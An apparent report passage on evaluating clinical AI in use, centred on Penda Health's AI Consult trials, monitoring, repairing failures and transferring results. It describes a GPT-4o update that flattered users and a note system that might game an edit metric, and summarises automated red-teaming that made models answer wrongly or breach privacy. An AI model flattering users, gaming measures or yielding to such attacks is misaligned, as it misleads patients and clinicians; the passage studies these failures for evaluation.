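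Models also change faster than journals publish. The *Nature Medicine* researchers posted their first results on 1 December 2025, in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). They updated the models before the paper came out in June 2026, but by then Feng and colleagues were testing GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers could rerun a benchmark in that time, but rerunning a trial with thousands of patients would not have been feasible.

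But a trial also tests whether staff see the warning, whether they have time to act on it and whether the hospital has a bed for the patient. A new version of the model doesn't change any of these. A trial of an old model can therefore still reveal that these arrangements don't work, but it can't show that a much better model would fail in the same way. Repeating a trial is most worthwhile when the model itself caused the poor result.

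The most serious objection to running a trial is that patients go without a helpful tool while researchers collect evidence. Penda's figures allow a rough estimate of that harm. Suppose AI Consult lowers treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8%. A trial large enough to detect this would need about 110,000 patients in each group, which together equal about six and a half months of Penda's visits. Withholding the tool from the control group would lead to about 220 avoidable failures. If the tool instead raised failures by the same amount, giving it to everyone would cause about 800 extra failures a year, and Penda would probably never find out without a comparison group.

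Nobody knows in advance which of the two is true, so the trial is fair to both groups. If a clinic's staff are unwilling to withhold the tool, they can introduce it site by site in random order. Every site eventually gets the tool, and those still waiting serve as the comparison.

Doctors and patients already use generative AI. Topol's *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* cites a March 2026 survey of 1,700 US doctors in which 72% used it for at least one purpose and 35% used it in direct patient care. A trial of a widely available chatbot would not delay access to it, and would show whether the people who already use it are better off.

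### From a benchmark to routine use

Raman and colleagues propose that the people who design a benchmark should publish a BenchmarkCard with it, a short form that states what the test assumes. A clinic then checks each assumption against its own plans. They filled one in for the test that the Oxford researchers gave the chatbots on their own:

| Question | Designers' answer | Does it hold for patients using a chatbot? |
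|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Three experienced physicians, with four others reviewing | No, patients write their own |
| Do they contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Partly, since patients leave things out |
| Is there more than one message? | No | No, patients hold a conversation |
| Does the model make the final decision? | Yes | No, the patient does |
| What does the score count? | Correct answers from the model | No, results depend on what patients do |

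A clinic manager could read this card in a minute and see that the 95% score does not apply to patients. But the card records only what its designers know. None of its questions would have revealed that a model can answer image questions without the images, so stress tests are still needed. Raman and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards change anyone's decisions.

After reading the card, the clinic would test the doubtful assumptions, starting with those that a sample of real conversations can settle. Combined with the study designs that hospitals already use, this gives a sequence of seven stages:

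| Stage | Claim it can support | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The model has the necessary knowledge | Dangerous errors, or a score far below the alternatives |
| Real queries | It can answer what its users ask | A large fall in accuracy on users' own wording |
| User study | People decide better with it than without it | No improvement on what they use already |
| Silent trial | It works on this site's live cases | Accuracy below a limit set in advance |
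| Supervised pilot | It is safe while experts watch | More interventions than the limit allows |
| Randomised trial | It improves the measured outcome here | Harm, or a benefit too small to justify the cost |
| Monitoring | It still works | A clear decline, or a change that earlier tests didn't cover |

The passing score at the first stage should be low. Benchmarks don't reliably separate good models from slightly better ones, and a strict cut-off would exclude models with modest scores that have helped patients. At the second stage, a few hundred real queries are enough to reveal a large problem. If accuracy fell from 95% on the benchmark to 80% on 200 real queries, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure would run from about 74% to 86%, well below the benchmark score.

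The chatbots in the Oxford study would have failed at the third stage, because people who used them chose no better than people who didn't. A user study should include a control group of people who use their usual resources, because the chatbots might have looked useful if the researchers had compared participants only with people who had no help at all.

Silent trials suit tools that read records or images. The Toronto kidney model would have stopped at this stage, since it did no better than chance on live cases. Silent trials are harder to arrange for a chatbot because it needs someone to talk to. A clinic could run the chatbot on messages that patients have already sent to its nurses and compare its draft replies with the nurses' answers, but the chatbot couldn't ask the patients questions. For a tool aimed at staff, it may make sense to run the silent trial before the user study, so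 that staff don't spend time learning to use a model that can't read the hospital's data.

In one supervised pilot, Google's clinic study, physicians watched a chatbot take 98 patients' medical histories and never had to stop a chat on safety grounds. When an event doesn't occur in n attempts, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is approximately 3/n, or about 3% here. A clinic with 10,000 such chats a year could therefore still have about 300 that a physician ought to stop. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 chats without a stop.

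The physicians corrected or added to a few of the chats, and a patient at home would have had nobody to do this. The study therefore supports moving to a larger supervised trial with a comparison group, but not removing the supervision.

A randomised trial can end without a clear answer, as Penda's did. Before the trial, researchers can agree on the smallest benefit that would justify the tool's cost. If the whole confidence interval lies below that benefit, the clinic should stop using the tool. If the interval includes it, the trial was too small to decide, and the clinic has to choose between a larger trial and a cheaper tool.

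Monitoring rarely has a comparison group, so it is better at detecting faults than at measuring benefits. The simplest checks don't require a diagnosis. In Toronto, the model labelled every kidney as obstructed, and anyone counting its daily warnings would have noticed within days, long before the surgeons knew which infants needed an operation. A gradual decline is harder to spot, especially once doctors act on the warnings and prevent some of the illnesses the model predicted. A hospital can keep a comparison group by withholding alerts from a randomly chosen share of staff while the benefit is still in doubt.

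## How should failures found in use change a system?

Monitoring can show a clinic that something has gone wrong with an AI tool, but not what to change. During Penda Health's first study of AI Consult, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The tool had produced several red alerts advising the clinician to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. According to Korom and colleagues, it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Penda was not yet recording when staff acknowledged an alert, and red alerts did not always appear in the early weeks.

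The model had given sound advice, but the failure occurred somewhere between that advice and this child. The repair was needed there, and more medical training data would not have helped.

### From a failure to a repair

The first step is to record the failure with its context. For an alert that had no effect, the record should include the notes as they stood when the model read them, the model's exact response, the version in use, the time the alert appeared, and what the clinician did next. Without the time, investigators can't tell whether the clinician dismissed the alert or it appeared after the patient had left.

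The next step is to reproduce the failure. A language model can respond differently to the same text, so investigators should run the same notes through the same version several times. If the right warning appears in ten out of ten runs, the model is probably not at fault. If it appears in only five, the model or its instructions are unreliable, and a single successful run after a repair would be weak evidence that the repair worked.

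Investigators can then look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. They might complete the notes, reword the instructions, or show the same alert earlier in the visit. Each cause needs a different repair:

| Cause | What investigators would find | Matching repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Wrong advice despite complete notes and clear instructions | A better model or further training |
| Instructions | Good advice once the instructions include a missing local rule | Rewrite the instructions |
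| Interface | A correct warning that was hidden, late or lost among others | Change when and how alerts appear |
| User | A clinician who saw the warning but misunderstood or distrusted it | Explain the tool, and ask clinicians why they disagree |
| Workflow | A clinician who agreed but had already sent the patient home | Change the order of the work |
| Measure | Good care that received a bad score | Change the measure |

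Penda's safety reports show why this sorting matters. Staff filed seven reports about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult. In three cases, including the infant's, the tool gave advice that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed it. In three others, it failed to suggest a safer course, for example when a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. A model with more medical knowledge might have prevented these three. In the seventh, the tool could not have helped because the clinician had not entered the necessary details or the patient had left too soon.

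Improving a model has limited benefit if clinicians often don't act on its warnings. Suppose a model flags 90% of dangerous mistakes and clinicians correct half of those, so 45% of all dangerous mistakes get corrected. Training the model to flag 95% would raise that total only to 47.5%. If clinicians instead corrected three-quarters of the mistakes flagged by the original model, the total would rise to 67.5%.

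Training the model further could still help indirectly if clinicians ignore alerts because too many are wrong. But the model may lack local knowledge rather than medical knowledge. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), AI Consult at first raised alerts when a child's record had no blood pressure reading, although Penda doesn't routinely measure children's blood pressure. Adding a line about this practice to the model's instructions can fix the problem, while training on more medical textbooks would not.

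After the repair, the team tests the new version on cases it did not use to design the repair, then measures its performance again in use. If the failure was that clinicians ignored a warning, the team has to measure whether they now act on correct warnings, since the model's accuracy may not have changed.

### How Penda revised AI Consult

Penda had built simpler software into its patient records in 2019 and 2020, using fixed decision trees for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines had risen from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%, though Penda was also making other improvements at the time. The decision trees worked well but covered too few of the problems clinicians see in a day.

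The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button and chose a topic. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no harmful advice, but their assessment may have been too generous. The review of an earlier tool at 16 Kenyan clinics, probably the same one, found actively harmful advice in about 8% of visits. At that rate, a sample of 100 would almost certainly have contained some, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards.

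Penda treated low uptake as a design problem, and in January 2025 it introduced a version that runs in the background of every visit. It took several attempts to get the timing of the alerts right. Penda first ran the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The team then changed the check to run when a clinician finishes typing in a field, such as the diagnosis, and leaves it.

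Testing also exposed a fault in the software. If a red alert appeared while a clinician was typing, clicking to acknowledge it set off another check of the unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert. Engineers changed the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer started a new check.

Penda added examples to the model's instructions to set how serious a problem had to be for each alert colour. Gaps in the patient's history had triggered too many red alerts, so Penda relaxed that rule, but a record without vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still triggered one. The alerts about missing history were not unreasonable, but satisfying them all would have changed the clinicians' note-taking too drastically.

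Penda also changed the interface. An early design showed only red alerts, so Penda added the yellow bell for less serious problems. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw no alert would wait in case one was coming.

After the launch, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that responses had become slow because so many people were using the tool at once. Earlier tests had missed this problem, which meant advice could come too late to be useful. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. To avoid delays, Penda also preferred a fast model to one that reasons for longer before it answers.

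These changes did not solve the problem of ignored alerts. In the first month, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last check in any category was still red. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who had the tool and for the control group, for whom it ran silently, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found that they were generally good, and concluded that it had to work directly on getting clinicians to act on them.

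From March 2025, respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and weaknesses and coached others in using it. Clinical leaders discussed real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert. Penda also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues', which surprised many of them. Some clinicians had been writing up visits after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so coaches asked them to write their notes during the visit.

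### Did the revisions work?

The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed near 40% in the control group. The tool's effect on errors also seemed to grow. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than the control group, and in the following seven weeks they made 12.7% fewer. The reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4% to 16.0%.

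Korom and colleagues regard this as evidence that the encouragement worked. It is good evidence that clinicians resolved more alerts, because the control group's rate did not change, but weaker evidence that coaching reduced errors. Penda improved the speed, the instructions and the coaching within a few weeks of each other, while clinicians were also gaining practice, so nobody can separate the effects. The confidence intervals for the two periods are also wide enough that the growth in either effect could be due to chance. The reduction in test-ordering errors shrank slightly, from 13.8% to 10.3%.

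Despite the encouragement, the left-in-red rate among the clinicians who ignored the most alerts worsened again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had lost interest. Acting on alerts also took time. Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes per visit with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, although the later randomised trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

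Agweyu and colleagues report that that trial, which found no significant effect on treatment failure, added no incentives to use the tool. Officers fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that reviewers examined. Users may therefore need continuing encouragement, though the two studies measured uptake differently.

### When a measure becomes a target

A clinician can lower their left-in-red rate by treating patients better or by writing notes that clear the model's alerts. If an alert appears because the note doesn't say whether a child's chest is clear, typing "chest clear" may remove it whether or not the clinician has listened. Writing notes just to clear alerts becomes more tempting once managers rank clinicians by the rate.

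This is another example of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Goodhart first noticed the effect in monetary policy, where statistical patterns tended to collapse once people used them for control. A benchmark can fail in the same way if developers train on its questions, report only their best results, or adjust a model to please its graders.

The left-in-red rate partly reflected quality. The physicians who reviewed the notes found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the tool's last check of the treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For the choice of tests, however, the error rate did not clearly differ by colour. Penda could check whether the measure is losing its value by regularly asking physicians to review a random sample of visits that ended in green. If the error rate in those visits rises while the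 left-in-red rate falls, clinicians are probably writing their notes to satisfy the model.

### Repaired cases and new cases

Developers can pair each failed case they find with a better answer and use it as training data, or keep the case as a test that every later version has to pass. Both uses are sensible, but neither shows how many failures remain.

Suppose a clinic finds that its AI system failed in 40 of 400 visits, an error rate of 10%. The developers study all 40 failures, rewrite the instructions and train the model on corrected answers. The new version gets 36 of the 40 right, which is 90% of the known failures. On 1,000 new visits, however, the old version makes 100 errors and the new one makes 80, a reduction of only 20%. The error rate on new visits therefore falls from 10% to 8%, whereas a 90% reduction would have brought it down to 1%.

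Some repairs are too narrow. A rule about one antibiotic doesn't help a patient who needs a different one. Repairs can also cause new errors, as when a model that used to miss infections starts recommending antibiotics too often. The new version might correct 35 of the old version's 100 errors but add 15 new ones.

The developers should run both versions on the same 1,000 new visits. If the new version corrected 35 errors and added 15, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. If they tested each version on a different set of 1,000 visits, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 4.5, and they could not rule out that the new version was no better.

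The new visits form a held-out test, which nobody may use to train or adjust the system. Even a held-out test loses value if developers keep consulting it. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that once developers choose a model by its test score, the model and the test are no longer independent, even if nobody has seen the questions. Suppose 20 versions all have a true error rate of 10%, and their errors are unrelated. On a test of 200 cases, the best version will typically have an error rate of about 6% by luck. Developers who pick that version and report its result will think they have removed two-fifths of the errors.

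In practice, the damage is often smaller. The same paper cites an analysis of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting, meaning good scores that don't carry over to new cases. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites researchers who built new versions of two popular image benchmarks. Models lost 3% to 15% of their accuracy on one and 11% to 14% on the other, mostly because the new images differed from the old ones, not because developers had reused the old test too often.

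These results offer a clinic only limited reassurance, because competitors usually see only a score, whereas someone repairing a medical tool reads each failed case and writes a rule for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a private test set and regularly adding new examples to benchmarks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling developers only whether a revised system has passed, and making the test stricter to allow for what they could learn from a series of such decisions. A clinic has an easier option, because new patients arrive every day. It can test each version on the previous week's visits and then release those cases to the developers.

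### What clinicians' ratings and edits show

Asking physicians to review notes is expensive, so developers also look for failures in the ratings clinicians already give to answers and the corrections they make to drafts. At Penda, clinicians rated 12.5% of AI Consult's responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. Positive ratings are weak evidence of usefulness. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer whose patient had a heart defect, told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they are seldom wrong.

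In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which answers clinicians would reject. They studied a language model built into the patient records of a US academic medical centre, where clinicians can rate each answer thumbs up or thumbs down. A simple statistical model estimated the chance of a thumbs down before the language model answered, and reached an AUROC of 0.72 over four and a half months of new questions.

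Predictions based only on the question's text scored about 0.62. They improved when the researchers added the clinician's job, their department and which language model would answer. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. Some physicians complained of false information or missing details. The nurse practitioners may have needed only a general summary, and they may also have missed errors that a physician would have caught. The ratings therefore show whether an answer satisfied a particular user, not whether it was correct.

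Clinicians rated only 1.6% of about 75,000 interactions. Residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, used the system often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more often. A developer who trained the system on these ratings would adapt it to the clinicians who give ratings rather than to its typical users.

The predictions are also too inaccurate to be the only basis for withholding answers. With a strict setting, the statistical model flagged 25 questions. Clinicians rejected the answers to 22 of them, but the model missed another 146 rejections. With a lenient setting, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections but also flagged 248 of the 259 answers that clinicians accepted. A setting between these two could help a hospital choose which answers to check first.

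Edits are more plentiful than ratings, because clinicians have to review and sign every note. Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, propose a measure based on them. Both work for Knowtex, a company whose AI drafts notes from patients' visits. Their measure, called effort reduction, is

ER = amount of the draft the clinician keeps / total length of the draft.

Knowtex reports an ER of 97.99% across more than a million signed notes. But if a clinician deletes ten words from a 500-word draft, the ER is 98% whether those words were a clumsy phrase or the wrong dose of a drug. Additions don't lower the ER, so if the draft leaves out the patient's chest pain and the clinician adds it, the ER can still be 100%.

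The more basic problem is that a note may be unedited because it is correct or because nobody read it. Kang and Zhang acknowledge this and suggest comparing the share of text kept with the time spent on review, since a long note that a clinician approves in three seconds probably wasn't reviewed properly. They also call for checking signed notes against the facts. But they don't publish review times or the results of those checks, and they withhold figures on how complete the drafts were and how many went unsigned. They admit that without this information, readers can't tell whether clinicians kept important medical content or standard text that they never intended to change.

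Knowtex also trains its system on the clinicians' corrections, so the measure is a training target. The system could raise its score by writing more accurate notes, or by writing vague ones that clinicians don't bother to correct. To show which had happened, the company would have to publish an independent check of randomly chosen notes against recordings of the visits.

A similar problem arose outside medicine in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. The update had looked good in OpenAI's usual tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers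 had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It said it would add one.

### Searching for failures automatically

Developers can find some failures before users do by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, automated this process for 15 language models. They started with exam questions that a model had answered correctly. An AI agent then altered each question for up to five rounds, choosing its next change based on the model's last answer. It could add an irrelevant story, a misleading hint or an impossible measurement, or ask which treatment was *not* suitable.

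In the median model, 94% of correct answers eventually became wrong. The most resistant model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions. The six best models on HealthBench also failed more than 70% of the time under attack.

The agent kept trying until the model failed or the attempts ran out, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary patients. If each attempt independently had a 40% chance of causing an error, at least one of five attempts would cause one about 92% of the time. No patient or clinician used the models in these tests, so the study shows which kinds of pressure can cause failures, not how often patients exert them. *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), an article from MCML, a research centre where several of the researchers work, goes further and claims that the study shows why medical AI fails in the real world.

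In tests closer to normal use, the researchers wrote 81 requests that a model could fulfil only by breaching patients' privacy. With no tricks, the models breached privacy in 86% of cases on average. Telling them to follow privacy law lowered this to 67%. This instruction only partly fixed the problem, so a hospital would also need to limit which records the model can access.

In another test, adding one sentence that appealed to a common bias, such as deference to a senior colleague, changed the models' recommendations in 81% of cases. Changes to the patient's identity, language or emotional tone each did so in about 24%. A clinic could look for both problems in its own records, since notes often mention another doctor's opinion.

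Pan and colleagues suggest using the failures as training data, but developers would have to check them first. The software that detected false medical claims was right only 82% of the time on a test set, so a model trained on its output would learn some of the software's mistakes. Pan and colleagues also warn that developers could tune their models to these particular attacks. One safeguard is to leave some types of attack out of training and use them only for testing. If a model trained to ignore irrelevant stories also becomes better at resisting misleading hints, the improvement has probably generalised.

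### Who reports failures and who may fix them

A finding is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Penda's quality team could rewrite the instructions for AI Consult and coach the clinicians. Changing the timing of the alerts also involved the supplier of Penda's patient-record software, and only OpenAI could retrain GPT-4o. A clinic that buys a finished product may be able to change only how its staff use it, so its contract should specify who receives reports of failures and how quickly they must respond.

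Any member of Penda's staff can file a safety report, and the quality team reviews every one. Because AI Consult also ran silently for the control group, the team could check whether its hidden alerts might have helped those patients. The alerts might have helped the patients in three of the control group's five reports, including a young adult with chest pain who died.

Reports reveal serious failures but not how common failures are, because people don't report mistakes they haven't noticed. Staff filed 12 reports over ten weeks and almost 40,000 visits, while physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found treatment errors in about half.

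Companies must also report some failures to a regulator. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. Fixing the device can also require the FDA's permission, because the agency authorised a particular version.

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get some of that permission in advance. According to *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Akin Gump, 2024), a law firm's summary of an earlier version of the guidance, a plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their effects. The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and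 Szewczyk, 2025) explains that once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. Other changes may still need one.

For example, the maker of a sepsis model might plan to retrain it every year on data from recent patients. The plan could require each new version to catch at least as many cases as the old one on a held-out test, without more false alarms. A version that passed could go to hospitals straight away. If the FDA had authorised the model only for adults, the company would have to apply again to use it on children.

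Such plans suit changes that a manufacturer can foresee, but tests in use often reveal faults that nobody expected, such as the image format that disabled the Toronto kidney model. They also apply only to products that the FDA regulates as devices, and the AI devices it had authorised by 2024 included no language models. Much of what Penda did, such as coaching clinicians and asking them to write notes during the visit, changed people's work rather than the software, so such a plan would not cover it.

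The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, but the EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

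## When does a finding from one sector apply to another, or to AI as a whole?

Penda's managers learnt that clinicians often ignored correct alerts. A hospital in another country can safely conclude from this that accurate advice doesn't guarantee better decisions. A law firm might conclude that professionals ignore warnings that arrive after they have made up their minds, but it has to check whether its lawyers work under similar conditions. In Penda's randomised trial, clinical officers fully followed only a fifth of the AI tool's urgent alerts. A government that assumed the same figure applied to professionals in general would probably be wrong.

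### Guarantees, mechanisms and numbers

A high benchmark score does not guarantee that an AI system will be useful. In the Oxford trial, chatbots were excellent at naming conditions from written cases, yet people who used them did no better than the control group. A guarantee would have to hold in every sector, so this one counterexample refutes it, and researchers don't need to repeat the trial in law or teaching first.

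A single trial can disprove the claim that high benchmark scores always mean a system is useful, but it can't rule out a weaker claim, such as that they do for nine systems out of ten. The claim that benchmarks never predict performance in use is also false, because Google's eye-screening system did well in tests and later found more sight-threatening disease among Thai patients than specialists did.

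A mechanism is an account of how a result comes about. In the Oxford trial, many conversations went wrong because the right advice depended on certain details, participants didn't know which ones mattered, and the chatbot didn't ask for them. These conditions can occur together outside medicine. A tenant asking a chatbot whether her landlord can evict her might not know to mention when she received the notice, although her deadline for replying depends on that date. If the chatbot doesn't ask, it may give her the wrong deadline. We would expect fewer of these errors where one of the conditions is missing, such as when the user is a housing lawyer who knows to include the date.

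The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over from one sector to another. In the Oxford trial, the gap between the chatbots alone and the participants using them was five times as large for naming a condition as for choosing what to do, even though the people and chatbots were the same. There is no reason to expect either gap to reappear among tenants.

### Adjusting an effect for different users

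Researchers can sometimes use the results of an experiment to calculate a causal effect in a new population that they can observe but not experiment on. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a licence to do this and set out when it is legitimate.

In their main example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall Los Angeles result may not apply to them. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, the result for New York is

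P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z).

Here y is the outcome, z is an age group, and do(x) means that researchers give everyone treatment x instead of letting people choose. The asterisk marks New York. The formula takes the Los Angeles result for each age group, multiplies it by the share of New Yorkers in that group, and adds up the products.

The same method works for an AI tool. Suppose a trial finds that a tool raises the share of correct decisions by 12 percentage points among novices and makes no difference to experts. In an office where 70% of the staff are novices, the average gain is

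0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 0 = 8.4 points.

In an office where 20% are novices, the average gain is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.4 points. The tool is equally good in both offices, but a manager at the second office who relied on the first's average would expect 3.5 times the real benefit. In the customer support study, beginners also gained far more than experts.

To make this adjustment, researchers have to measure the effect separately for novices and experts in the trial, and the new office has to count how many of each it employs. The effect within each group must also be the same in both places, which the formula doesn't guarantee. The formula also can't be used to estimate the effect on groups that were not in the trial, such as apprentices.

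The effect within a group can change if the group's label is only a stand-in for what matters. Suppose the trial defined novices as people with less than two years' experience, and the second office hires only outstanding graduates. Its novices may already work almost as well as experts elsewhere and gain 3 points instead of 12. The average gain would then be 0.6 points rather than 2.4.

Pearl and Bareinboim make this point with language skills, which in their example have no effect on the treatment but tend to go with age. Suppose researchers recorded people's language skills but not their ages, and found that skills differ between Los Angeles and New York. If this is because New Yorkers learn languages younger, the average effect measured in Los Angeles applies to New York without adjustment. If it is because New Yorkers are older, the average needs adjusting. The data on skills can look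 identical in both cases, so researchers have to know why the populations differ to choose the right calculation.

Adjustment is also more complicated when the tool itself changes the factor researchers want to adjust for. For example, they may want to adjust for how often clinicians read warnings, but there are no warnings to read until the tool arrives. Suppose clinicians with the tool make the right decision for 80% of patients when they read its warnings and 50% when they don't. In the trial clinic they read 90% of the warnings, so they are right for 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77% of patients. In a busier clinic they read only 40%, so they are right for 62%.

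The busier clinic has to switch the tool on for a while and count to get that 40% figure, because its existing records can't provide it. This takes much less work than a full trial because nobody has to follow the patients, but it assumes that reading a warning helps just as much in the busier clinic. If clinicians there skim the warnings between patients, the true figure will be below 62%.

Research papers seldom state the assumptions under which their results would apply elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to list "threats", or reasons why a result might not apply. Listing threats looks prudent and invites less criticism than stating an assumption. A clinic manager would learn more from a stated assumption, because she can check whether it holds in her clinic.

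### What else a cause needs

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright argues that a cause usually produces its effect only with the help of other conditions, which she calls support factors. Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen. A trial can show that a cause worked in one place without revealing which support factors it needed, because they were present for everyone in the trial.

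An accurate warning about a patient also needs support factors to lead to treatment. A clinician has to see it in time and agree with it, and the clinic has to have the treatment. Suppose clinicians see 90% of warnings in time and agree with 80% of those, and the treatment is in stock 90% of the time. If these are independent, about 65% of warnings lead to treatment. The figure falls to 36% in a clinic that has the treatment only half the time, and to zero in one that never has it, however accurate the model is.

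Google's eye-screening system needed good light and a fast internet connection, which some Thai clinics lacked. A developer who had tested it only in well-equipped clinics might not have realized it needed either.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult, Penda's tool, might do more good in clinics with lower standards. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, which left fewer errors for the tool to prevent. But a clinic with lower standards may also lack electronic records, or staff who fill them in while the patient is still there, and the tool depends on both of these support factors. Only a study in such clinics could show whether the benefit of having more errors to prevent would outweigh the effect of missing support factors.

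### Predicting the effect at a new clinic

Results can also vary between places for reasons that nobody has identified. Researchers can estimate how much they vary by running a study at several sites. The Kenyan trial, which found no significant effect on treatment failure overall, took place at 16 clinics. Agweyu and colleagues ran an additional analysis that allowed the effect of AI Consult to differ between clinics. The average odds ratio was 0.76, with a 95% credible interval from 0.50 to 1.12, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range, given the data and the statistical model.

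The estimated standard deviation of the clinics' true effects, written τ, was 0.22 on the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. Statisticians use this scale because it puts halving the odds and doubling them equally far from no effect. A clinic one standard deviation below or above the average would have an odds ratio of about 0.61 or 0.95.

The manager of a similar clinic that was not in the trial faces two kinds of uncertainty. The average effect is uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.21 on the log scale, and her clinic may differ from the average. A rough calculation combines them:

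√(0.21² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.30.

The logarithm of 0.76 is about −0.27, so the 95% range for her clinic is

exp(−0.27 ± 1.96 × 0.30) ≈ 0.42 to 1.37.

If treatment fails for 2% of her patients without the tool, this range is equivalent to between about 12 fewer and 7 more failures per 1,000 patients. The best estimate is that the tool would reduce failures at her clinic, but there is roughly an 18% chance that it would increase them.

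The variation between clinics, τ, is also uncertain, because each clinic had only about 12 treatment failures. Its 95% credible interval runs from 0.01 to 0.67. Agweyu and colleagues describe the variation as low, which is fair for their best estimate. But if τ were 0.67, the range of odds ratios for a new clinic would be about 0.19 to 3.0, so the tool could greatly reduce treatment failures there or triple their odds.

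Even the wider range applies only to clinics like those in the trial, which all belong to one private network in and around Nairobi. It doesn't cover rural public clinics. The trial also excluded people who needed emergency treatment or came for planned visits such as vaccinations, so it can't show how the tool would affect their care.

### Why a larger medical trial can't settle the matter for other sectors

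The Kenyan researchers could estimate variation between clinics because they had 16 of them. Someone who wants to know how the effects of AI vary between sectors needs results from several sectors. If there are k sectors with n people studied in each, the standard error of the average effect across sectors is

√(B²/k + W²/(kn)),

where B is the spread between sectors and W is the variation between people within a sector. Adding people shrinks only the second part.

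Suppose the true effect of AI varies between sectors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A medical trial with a million patients would measure the effect in medicine almost exactly, but as an estimate of the average effect across all sectors, its result would still have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The researchers wouldn't know the size of that margin, because data from a single sector can't show how much the effect varies between sectors.

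Results from four or five sectors would help, though perhaps not much. Sixteen clinics in one network were not enough to show whether the variation between them was tiny or large. Sectors are also harder to compare than clinics because they use different measures, and a drop in exam scores cannot be averaged with an increase in customer issues resolved per hour.

The studies in education, customer support and software suggest that AI's effects vary widely between sectors. Turkish pupils learnt less with an ordinary chatbot, customer support agents became more productive, and experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 tools. These studies used different models and designs, so the sectors may not explain all of the difference.

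### What 28 cases can show

Mondal and Bhardwaj take a different route to a general claim. They argue that the same three failures recur across their 28 cases.

The first failure, called proxy displacement, occurs when developers treat an easily measured score as a measure of something more important without checking that the two are correlated. For example, one programme used software to score patients' risk by their predicted healthcare costs and offered extra care to those with high scores, on the assumption that costs reflect how ill people are. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, so the software could have predicted costs perfectly and still have selected the wrong patients. Correcting the problem would have raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

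Temporal collapse means mistaking short-term or assisted performance for a lasting ability. The Turkish pupils' school would have made this mistake if it had relied on their practice scores. Mondal and Bhardwaj also cite mental-health chatbots. Some reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but the evidence for a worthwhile benefit after longer periods is weak and inconsistent.

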